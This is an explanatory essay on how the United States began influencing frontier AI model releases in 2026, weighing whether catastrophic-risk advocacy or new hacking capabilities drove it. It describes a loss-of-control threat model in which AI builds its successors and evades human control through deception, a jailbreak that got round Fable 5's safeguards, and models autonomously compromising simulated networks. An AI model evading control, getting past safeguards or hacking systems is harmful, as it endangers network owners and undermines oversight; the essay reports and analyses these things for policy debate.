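# Did warnings of AI catastrophe bring about United States oversight of AI model releases?

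## How the United States came to review AI models before release

Release oversight is any government role in deciding when, to whom or on what conditions a developer releases a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. It ranges from voluntary arrangements, in which developers give government testers access to an unreleased model, to licensing, which makes government approval a legal condition of release.

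Donald Trump began his second term in January 2025 by promising to free AI companies from government constraint. Between April and July 2026, his administration objected to one company's plan to widen access to a model, invited all developers to show officials their models before release, ordered the company it had objected to earlier to cut off foreign users from two models, and asked a rival to hold back a launch. People who follow AI policy disagree about why the administration took these steps. Some credit or blame those who have warned for years that AI could cause a catastrophe. Others point to the models' new hacking ability, the government's lack of prepared rules, party politics or the commercial interests of the AI companies.

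### Who warns of catastrophe, and what they want

Catastrophic-risk advocacy is the organised effort to persuade governments and the public that advanced AI could cause mass death, human extinction or a loss of human control, and that policy should prevent these outcomes. Opponents call its advocates "doomers"; a more neutral name is "risk advocates".

Their case usually rests on two dangers. One is misuse. A model that can find flaws in software, or guide a novice through making a pathogen, gives many people an ability that only a few specialists had before. The other is loss of control. The Center for AI Safety, an American research and campaign group, described the usual version in its June 2026 newsletter, *AISN #75*. AI companies hand more and more of their own research to AI systems, which might at some point develop their successors without people. Progress would then speed itself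 up, and the result could be an AI far more capable than any human, which its makers could no longer direct. According to the group, companies see this risk but race anyway because each fears that the others will overtake it. This leads to a demand for government action, because if no company can risk slowing down alone, someone has to make all of them slow down together.

The people who argue this way include campaigners, academics, donors, and staff and leaders of the companies that build AI models. The campaign groups include the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on their safety practices and gave none of them better than a C+ in July 2026. The best-known academics are the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Many of the donors give through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do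 the most good. When the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI in May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it alongside Hinton and Bengio.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is in the most awkward position in this group because it sells frontier models while warning about them. On 4 June 2026 it published an essay arguing that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It said it would not pause alone, because doing so would let the least cautious developers catch up. Eight days later, Anthropic became the target of the year's most forceful federal action.

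Risk advocates also disagree about the remedy. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop, published a set of alternative plans in July 2026, which the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* summarises. In the plan the project prefers, the United States and China stop training new frontier models in 2029 while they install technology for checking on each other, then resume under agreed rules a year later. The document also considers a complete halt and a much weaker option, a voluntary slowdown by the leading companies. Anthropic wants Congress to pass a law letting the government block an unsafe release. This is close to licensing, but it can leave a developer free to act until officials object. Other advocates ask mainly for government testing or for transparency rules, which oblige developers to publish what they know about their models' dangers.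 A government that tests a model and then allows its release would therefore satisfy the advocates who asked for testing, but not those who want a pause.

### Federal policy from October 2023 to the summer of 2025

President Joe Biden issued the first federal rule aimed at frontier models when he signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Under section 4.2, the Secretary of Commerce was to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". Companies had to disclose their training plans and the security around them, who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers set during training that determine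 the model's output), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

The order used two definitions to set who had to report. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, with a lower limit of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also described the models it was meant to cover as large, broadly trained ones that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. For example, a model might make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might also find and exploit software flaws automatically, or evade human control through deception. This last example is the loss of control that worried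 risk advocates.

Section 4.2 of the order required companies to report the results of relevant tests to officials, but gave officials no power to hold a model back. This duty was narrower than some later accounts suggest. For example, Platformer's May 2026 column *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes the order as an instruction to perform safety tests and share the results before release.

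In addition to this compulsory reporting, the US AI Safety Institute, a small body inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced voluntary research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 orders and memoranda that he cancelled together, and contains no argument specific to AI. Three days later he signed another order, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

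Vice President JD Vance made the argument on 11 February at an international AI summit in Paris, saying that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", according to the text in The Spectator's *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. He also suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to use it against future competitors. Later retellings often omit his qualification that not all safety concerns "go out the window", which Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, noted with approval. At the same summit, the United States did not sign a declaration on safe and trustworthy AI that more than 60 nations, including China, signed, according to Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*. Other officials used harsher language than Vance. David Sacks, then the White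 House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex".

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would continue under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). He said that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation for too long, and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

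Much of the institute's work stayed the same. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of dangerous capabilities. The Department of Commerce told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These examples left out evasion of human control, which Biden's order had named. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, nonetheless welcomed the change. Writing for the group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie described it as continuing the institute's core mission. The administration had ended compulsory reporting, but it kept a federal office that could examine models before release if the developer agreed.

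### April to July 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so that they could repair their own systems first, and to more than 40 others that maintain critical software. The decision to limit access was Anthropic's own, but the company disclosed that it had been discussing the model's abilities with federal officials.

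By early May the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to the model from roughly 50 companies to 120. The main reason was security, according to Platformer. At the time, officials were also considering an executive order on new models, and one option was a formal government review before release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, widening a practice that was nearly two years old. According to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security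 Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the new administration's priorities.

Trump was due to sign the executive order on Thursday 21 May, with the heads of AI companies attending. He called off the signing that day and told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it". He said he was worried about competition with China. Some of the people who spoke to Nextgov said the signing was postponed because several of the invited executives could not come (*White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026). Two sources told Reuters that the draft would have set up a voluntary framework for developers to deal with the government before releasing certain models (*Trump postpones signing order on AI oversight*, 2026).

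He signed a version on 2 June. This "June order", titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. As part of that process, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, would decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", whom the government would help to choose.

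Under that wording, a developer shows its model to the government before even its selected early customers receive it. Many summaries instead describe the period as 30 days before public release. Another clause bars reading the section as authorizing any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* reports that the White House went further on social media, denying that it was conducting any oversight of AI models and saying that such oversight would chill free speech and innovation.

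The June order does not name CAISI, although it gives a consultative role to the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body. The Center for AI Safety cites reports that some officials wanted the traditional security agencies in charge, and that within days the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

On 9 June, a week after the signing, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Its abilities were similar to those of Mythos Preview, but it had safeguards meant to block their use for hacking. Selected organisations received Mythos 5, the same model without the strict safeguards. On 12 June, the government sent Anthropic a directive under export-control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. This "June directive" required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including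 its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were citizens, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that someone had shown officials a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. It had seen the technique uncover a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic complied but objected that the same standard would stop nearly all new frontier releases. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair process set out in statute. The warning had reportedly come from Amazon, whose researchers found the jailbreak. The Center for AI Safety took the warning more seriously, because Anthropic itself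 had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of trusted partners, saying the government had asked it to delay the wider release. It called the arrangement a short-term step that should not become the long-term default. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 after the two worked together on a system to detect and block jailbreak attempts. The model returned to users worldwide on 1 July. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* gives these dates and describes a letter from Lutnick recording Anthropic's agreement to collaborate with the government on future releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

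### Whether there is oversight, and what kind

Officials described these two releases in incompatible terms. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that the White House insisted it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release its model. The administration's own order disclaims any power to require preclearance.

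The contradiction is easier to resolve if the existence of release oversight is separated from its form. Oversight exists if the government has some part in a release. By that measure the White House's denial is wrong, because officials who ask for a delay and get one have taken part. The form of oversight includes whether a developer may refuse, which agency does the testing, what dangers it tests for, and what happens when a model does badly. Biden's order made reporting compulsory and listed evasion of human control among its concerns, but left the decision to release with the company. The June order makes access voluntary and provides for testing only of hacking ability. The separate June directive was compulsory and took effect within hours, under a body of law not intended for judging AI safety.

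The United States may have begun overseeing model releases for one reason and chosen the form of that oversight for another. Years of warnings might have made pre-release testing a familiar idea in Washington without influencing the choice of the NSA to decide which models it covers. A sudden leap in models' hacking ability might have forced any government to act, while the form of its action depended on which proposals were already available. The government was already testing unreleased models by agreement in 2024 and never entirely stopped, so the change to explain is that officials began in 2026 to influence who received a model and when.

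## The case that warnings of catastrophe prepared the restrictions

When officials began in 2026 to influence who received frontier models, opponents of AI regulation quickly blamed risk advocates, who had spent years calling these models dangerous and asking governments to step in. Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, attributed the June directive to the "ridiculous fear mongering" of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and added that "one reaps what one sows," according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

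People who make this charge can mean three different things. Some mean that a network with rich donors placed its ideas and its people in government. Others mean that years of warnings made government control of AI seem proper, so officials had a justification ready when they wanted one. The third claim is that the warnings led to the restrictions indirectly, through a single event. Anthropic, a company whose founders fear an AI catastrophe, tested a model for danger, announced what it found and held the model back, and the announcement alarmed officials in Washington. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. A network can be rich and well connected without having influenced anyone in 2026, and warnings can change what officials think acceptable without any donor paying for them.

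### Organised influence

David Sacks made the best-known version of this argument in November 2025, while he was still the White House adviser on AI. He argued on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces the figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has spent years mapping the groups that worry about AI catastrophe. She documents hundreds that promote strict regulation or a moratorium. She argues that much of their money comes from a small circle of donors in effective altruism, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy, gave by far the most. In her view the movement is "a top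 down one" rather than a grassroots one.

On this account, donors pay for research, think tanks and publicity, the publicity frightens the public, and politicians follow public opinion. Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the money had worked. In that poll, 83% of respondents in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with only 39% in the United States.

The claim about placing people goes back to at least 2023, when Politico described a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers in Washington. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) retold the story but said the network's policies favoured Silicon Valley, whereas Sacks thought they would hold it back.

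Opponents of a slowdown revived the argument in the autumn of 2026, after Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to "pace the frontier". The newsletter Dossier claimed that founders, employees and activists had posed as neutral experts while pursuing a political project to become the gatekeepers of AI. A second Dossier article divides them into believers, mostly effective altruists around San Francisco, who would halt AI development if they could, and companies such as Anthropic, which describe the danger as real but manageable in their own hands. According to the article, both camps want the right people in charge and therefore oppose open-source developers and small rivals. The article grants that most of these people are sincere and denies any secret conspiracy, since the argument is going on in public. This account is easier to defend than the plot Sacks alleged, because influence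 of this kind needs only money, shared aims and access.

The figures support the argument less than they appear to. Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion covers efforts to study or mitigate existential risk, including technical research, so it is not a lobbying budget. The poll compares two countries that differ in many ways besides Moskovitz's spending in one of them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes sympathetically about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about. If he is right, the donors spent a great deal to spread a fear that most of the public does not share. He also called the network "more fragmented and less sinister" than its critics suppose; many groups on Weiss-Blatt's map use similar language without necessarily coordinating. Amodei, who has an obvious interest in the matter, also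 denies responsibility for the public's mood. He attributes it instead to people's suspicion that companies or governments are devising new ways to cheat them (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*).

A bigger difficulty is that the restrictions came from an administration full of the network's enemies. Sacks served in it until the spring of 2026. His explanation of the June directive, as reported by Fortune (2026), was that Amodei refused what officials asked of him and the administration reluctantly issued the order, with no mention of infiltrators. Two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. Sacks objected to his former colleagues' policy, warning that the country was departing from Trump's pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Dossier's autumn article has a similar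 problem, because it describes an administration that rejected the call for a slowdown and a vice president who compared the companies' request for regulation to a possible "Trojan horse".

Someone who believes in organised influence can reply that agencies keep staff and habits when presidents change, so a network that lost the president's advisers could still have friends in the offices that test models. In May Platformer joked, at Sacks's expense, that what he had dismissed as the "doomer industrial complex" now included a growing number of federal agencies and Trump officials, but the column credited Mythos with the change of mind. Officials can come to agree with risk advocates without joining them, and telling whether a network or events persuaded them requires evidence of contact.

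### Legitimation

Warnings of catastrophe could legitimate restrictions if officials wanted control of a powerful technology and were looking for a reason that courts, allies and voters would accept. The officials would not have to believe that AI could cause extinction, or even care about it, and nobody would have to have placed anyone in government. By 2026, AI developers had been supplying such a reason for years. On 10 June, two days before the directive, Amodei published an essay that called Mythos the "emblematic example" of the threat that frontier models pose to national security. It also compared AI's strategic importance to that of nuclear weapons.

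The argument became public at the end of June, when the government began approving customers for GPT-5.6 one by one. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who has long warned about AI risk, called the arrangement "maximally terrible". Opponents of regulation replied that he had asked for this kind of control, and he collected their replies in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*. Matjaž Leonardis, who made the point most carefully, said that advocates had spent months trying to "legitimise government taking control of AI" and asked why they opposed it now that the government had done so.

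According to Mowshowitz, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen put it more bluntly, writing "you got what you wanted" in a post he then deleted. Mowshowitz also names Martin Casado, a partner in Andreessen's firm, among those who made the charge, but does not quote him. Casado had set out his general view eighteen months earlier in *Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst* (2024), which welcomed the veto of SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of frontier models, as a relief to supporters of "common-sense AI regulation".

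These three claims are different. Casado's article is about what policy should rest on. Andreessen says the outcome matched the request, which could be true even if the request had no effect. Only Leonardis suggests how the warnings might have worked, by making a government takeover respectable.

A narrower form of the argument holds that Anthropic's warnings backfired on the company itself. Constellation Research's *Anthropic shuts down Fable 5, Mythos 5* drew that conclusion as the models went offline, adding that the company appeared to be getting its wish for a slower pace. The Financial Times then counted words about risk, regulation or restrictions in official statements, social media posts and articles from 2026. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports that the count was 5 words in every 1,000 for Anthropic and Amodei, against 0.6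 for its main rival, OpenAI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, complained that Anthropic had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington", although he also condemned the directive as an escalation in the politicisation of AI.

A company that has told officials for months that its product is dangerous will struggle to persuade them that one particular hole in its safeguards is trivial. Anthropic had to attempt this in June, when it played down the jailbreak that Amazon had found. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, thought the government's response was "way out of line" with what the report contained. The researchers had found flaws by asking the model what an ordinary defender would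 ask. If Moussouris is right, months of alarming statements could explain why a small finding led to a drastic order, but so could inexperience or a grudge against the company.

The word count doesn't show which of the two arguments is right, because it measures how often Anthropic talked about danger, not whether any official was listening. Two weeks after the directive, the government held back a model from OpenAI, which had talked about danger an eighth as often. If officials punish the company that warns, OpenAI should have escaped. The backfire argument can perhaps explain why Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request. Leonardis's broader claim fits the OpenAI case better, since a justification for controlling dangerous models covers every developer that makes one, whether or not it gave warnings.

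Risk advocates can reply that they asked for different rules, and MTS Live's *6/25* explains the difference. Under the schemes that OpenAI and Anthropic proposed, the government would judge a model against a few defined dangers and could block it only until the developer had dealt with them. Amodei's June essay asked for compulsory testing by a qualified third party in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The system that was actually introduced let officials delay any release for any reason. MTS Live adds that advocates of a pause gained nothing either, because companies could keep developing models that the public no longer saw.

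This answer works against Andreessen, who claimed that the advocates got what they wanted. It works less well against Leonardis, who was talking about the principle of government control, not its details. People who take AI risk seriously had conceded much of this principle. When the White House first opposed wider access to Mythos, Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* called this "not necessarily a bad thing", because companies should not decide alone how to deploy such abilities. It also criticised the improvised way officials had acted.

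Mowshowitz had gone further in early June, when he wrote that the June order gave the executive branch "essentially unlimited leverage" but that people should be happy with it compared with the alternatives. When a critic reminded him of this three weeks later, he called the point "centrally fair" but answered that the order had been the best version still available and that the White House would have intervened without it. So at least one prominent advocate saw the risk of arbitrary control and accepted it in order to have any oversight, though that does not make him responsible for what officials later did.

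It is less clear that officials needed a justification from anyone. The pseudonymous commenter Teortaxes, whom Mowshowitz quotes, allowed that Amodei's statements may have contributed "on the margins", but thought that anyone who had seen *Terminator* would understand why a state might seize military-grade AI. The administration had also acted against an AI company without mentioning catastrophe. Before the argument over Mythos, it had tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not accept the Pentagon's terms for using its models.

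In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that risk advocates helped make the government want AI. He builds on an essay by the writer Casey Mock, and both start from the idea that people who predict imminent, world-changing AI are advertising it, whether or not they mean to. Marcus says these predictions helped make AI companies rich and helped convince the White House that the technology was critical to the nation's survival, so officials came to covet AI rather than fear it. If he is right, the warnings helped legitimize restrictions by feeding the government's ambition, which would explain why a government might restrict a model and rush to use it at the same time.

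But Marcus has to show that the predictions, not the products, impressed the officials. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) looked at a similar claim, that talk of existential risk drives hype and investment, and found no evidence for it. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the money and the rapid development that followed made people worry. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper is not neutral. By the same reasoning, models that were visibly becoming more powerful could have produced both the warnings and the government's interest, with neither causing the other.

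Some advocates reply that they merely told the truth. Mowshowitz insists that the government was responding, however badly, to a real problem, and he mocks the idea that everyone would be better off if nobody had mentioned it. He may be right about the problem, but a true warning can still have bad political effects. If an official uses an accurate statement to justify an arbitrary order, the statement helped bring about the order. The person who made the statement may well not deserve blame, but that is a separate moral question.

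### The indirect path

The remaining version starts from what Anthropic did rather than what it said over the years. In *The AI Industry as You Know It Died Today*, Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, says the government "took inspiration" from Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview in April. His evidence is that the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 came afterwards. Romero also believes that Anthropic wanted this result. That is harder to accept, since he also says the company explicitly did not want an opaque, improvised slowdown that bound only American developers. But the indirect path does not depend on what Anthropic wanted.

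Something similar had happened on a smaller scale in November 2025, when Anthropic published an account of a large cyberattack that it said an AI had carried out with almost no human oversight. The Decoder reports that Senator Chris Murphy then called for tougher regulation, and that LeCun accused the company of using questionable studies to frighten politicians into rules that would shut out open models.

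Swoboda and colleagues test popular arguments by rewriting them as numbered premises, and this one benefits from the same treatment:

1. Anthropic's founders believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Because they believe this, the company tested Mythos Preview for dangerous hacking ability, announced the results and withheld the model.
3. The announcement and the withholding alarmed federal officials, who would not otherwise have become alarmed at about that time.
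4. Because they were alarmed, officials opposed wider access to Mythos, drew up the June order and restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.
5. Therefore fear of an AI catastrophe helped to cause the release oversight of 2026.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, but some people doubt the second. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathizes with cynics who see scaremongering as marketing, and points out that Anthropic released a guarded version of the model it had called too dangerous only two months after announcing it. If the cynics are right, the announcement still alarmed officials, but Anthropic made it for marketing rather than out of fear. The fourth premise has to be checked against the record of each decision.

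The argument depends most on its third premise, which makes one claim about what alarmed officials and another about what would have happened without the supposed cause. The usual objection is to the second claim, since rival models soon showed similar abilities and officials might have met the problem anyway. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 eleven weeks after Mythos Preview, and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes its top model as comparable to Mythos. The White House had already previewed that model's abilities, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. In late June, Axios also reported two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. If all this is right, Anthropic brought the alarm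 forward by a few months at most.

The first of two replies is that OpenAI might have handled the release of GPT-5.6 differently if Anthropic's Mythos had not attracted so much attention. OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the June directive, but nothing in that report shows that the work began before April. Without the attention to Mythos, OpenAI might have put GPT-5.6 on general sale with a few pages of safety documentation, which officials might have read late or not at all.

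The other reply to the objection is that if other models could already do what Mythos did, and nobody in Washington had panicked about them, then the announcement rather than the ability caused the alarm. Critics made a similar argument within days. Aisle, an AI security company, claimed that smaller and cheaper models could reproduce much of the analysis that Anthropic had presented, and LeCun dismissed the whole affair as "drama", as Telecomlive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun* reports.

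That reply depends on how alike the models were. Mowshowitz warned against confusing the ability to reproduce one of Mythos's findings with the ability to do what only Mythos could. Confirming a flaw after someone has pointed to the right piece of code is easier than searching an entire operating system for it. He also put Chinese models generally about nine months behind, and expected openly available models to reach Mythos's level within about a year. Depending on whose estimate is right, officials would have faced the same problem between the summer of 2026 and the summer of 2027. The indirect path therefore explains the date of the restrictions better than their existence. The date may have mattered, because with another year officials might have had rules ready.

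Even if sound, the argument would not show that catastrophic-risk advocacy changed federal policy, as some who use it want. Advocacy is organised persuasion, whereas Anthropic tested a product and declined to sell it, and the danger it announced was hacking. The conclusion therefore refers to fear of catastrophe rather than advocacy. People with that fear may have changed federal policy by building and examining a model, which no campaign group could have done, so donors to campaign groups can take neither credit nor blame for the change.

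### What each version predicts

If organised influence explains the restrictions, some of the people who drafted the June order or argued for the June directive should have received money from the donors or belonged to groups that did. Drafts should use the groups' wording, and decisions should move closer to the groups' requests after meetings with them. The restrictions should also address loss of control to some extent, since it worries these groups more than hacking does. It would be strong evidence against this version if the deciding officials had no such ties and the advocates learned of each decision from the newspapers.

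Legitimation leaves less evidence, because an idea can spread without a meeting. Still, officials who relied on the warnings should have quoted Amodei or cited the industry's own statements about danger in their letters, interviews and court filings, especially when someone challenged their right to act. There should also be signs that they wanted control before they had a reason for it. The years of warnings added little if officials talked only about a specific test result or jailbreak and would have acted on the same evidence from a company that had never warned of anything.

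Dates are the most important evidence for testing the indirect path. If warnings led to oversight this way, there should be no plans to review releases before Anthropic told officials about Mythos, and many soon afterwards. The government's scheme should also resemble Anthropic's own, in which a list of trusted partners receives a model first. An earlier draft order would be evidence against the indirect path, as would proof that government testers had found the hacking ability themselves. Officials naming Mythos as their reason would not settle the matter, since they would say the same if the ability alone had alarmed them. The best test would be what officials did when they learned of an equally capable model that its developer had not announced.

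## The case that a dangerous capability and a lack of preparation produced them

Risk advocates usually answer the charge against them by arguing that AI systems could break into computer networks on their own by the spring of 2026, and that any government that learned of this would have wanted a say in who used them. Their second claim, which is independent of the first, is that the restrictions came out so badly because opponents of regulation had spent years blocking rules, so officials had none ready.

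Mowshowitz gives the plainest version of the argument from capability. He calls both the June order and the talk about danger symptoms of the situation that led to the restrictions, and he regards the talk as an attempt to solve the problem. He thinks the White House would have intervened without the order, and points out that OpenAI had already agreed to let officials review its models and that officials had made clear their request was effectively a demand.

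He argues that growing hacking ability caused both the warnings and the restrictions. If so, they would have appeared together even if no official had ever listened to a risk advocate. The argument holds only if the ability was real and officials reacted to it rather than to what other people said about it.

The dates complicate this explanation, because Biden's 2023 order named models that find and exploit software flaws long before any model could do it well. The early warnings were therefore forecasts, and they circulated in Washington for three years, long enough to influence how officials interpreted later news.

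### What the tests found

The best public evidence on the models' ability comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested AI systems' hacking ability since 2023. One of its tests simulates a 32-step attack across about 20 machines on a company's network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model had completed it until April 2026, when Mythos Preview took over the whole simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

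Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed the attack, initially in 2 of 10 runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May the institute published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos also became the first model to complete a shorter simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

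Ten runs each are too few to rank the two models reliably. The gap between 3 and 2 means almost nothing, and the gap between 6 and 3 could be luck. But no earlier model had succeeded even once, so it is much harder to dismiss several successes by two rival companies' models as luck.

The AI Security Institute also estimates the length of hacking task that a model can complete unaided. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that to 4.7 months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute's report, says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, but leaves open whether a new, faster trend has begun. The institute's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results show that a model could take over a poorly defended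 network, but not how likely it would be to take over a well-defended one.

Part of the government had also seen the capability first-hand and did not have to rely on Anthropic's account. By early May the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Microsoft products, according to Platformer, and Transformer cited reports that the model's speed impressed agency staff. The New York Times reported that some officials wanted a review system to "get ahead of models like Mythos". According to the extract in Slashdot's *White House Considers Vetting AI Models Before They Are Released* (2026), their proposal gave the government first access to new models but no power to block a release. This is good evidence that the capability influenced officials, though Anthropic's announcement could have drawn their attention to it.

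### What the security experts disputed

On 14 June, two days after the directive, security professionals led by Alex Stamos, once Facebook's chief security officer, wrote an open letter asking the government to withdraw it. More than 40 people had signed by that evening. SC Media reports that the letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", went to Lutnick and to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), the signatories argued that the government had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". They said that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and a Chinese model could all do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

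The letter only partly weakens the capability explanation, because Stamos distinguished between the models. He told Axios that Fable 5 could show that a flaw was exploitable, which helps defenders as well as attackers, but that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to vetted organisations, could carry out a complete attack by themselves. So the experts agreed that a dangerous capability existed but denied that the public had been given it. If they were right, the capability explains why officials worried about Mythos in April and May, but not why they cut off Fable 5 in June. Many signatories defend networks for a living and wanted the tool back, so they have an interest in the outcome, but they are also the people best placed to judge the finding.

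The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that government action against one model would not help, because the problem was the general rise of AI capabilities.

The evaluations that Axios reported in late June, in which Chinese systems matched U.S. ones on cybersecurity, seem to support him. *Chinese AI model catches up to U.S. frontier labs on cybersecurity capabilities* (Hemmadi, 2026) summarised a Wall Street Journal report from about the same time that GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), was as good as Mythos at finding software flaws but weaker at other tasks. UnHerd (2026) objected that one benchmark could not show that China was ahead, because Chinese models still lagged in working autonomously.

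American and British government testers then found that Chinese models still trailed the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published on 8 July, put the model's hacking ability level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reached the same result on short tasks, but on long simulated attacks it found GLM-5.2 comparable to a model from November 2025. Overall it put the Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The claim that they had caught up therefore seems true of finding flaws, at least on the test the Journal described, but not of carrying out whole attacks.

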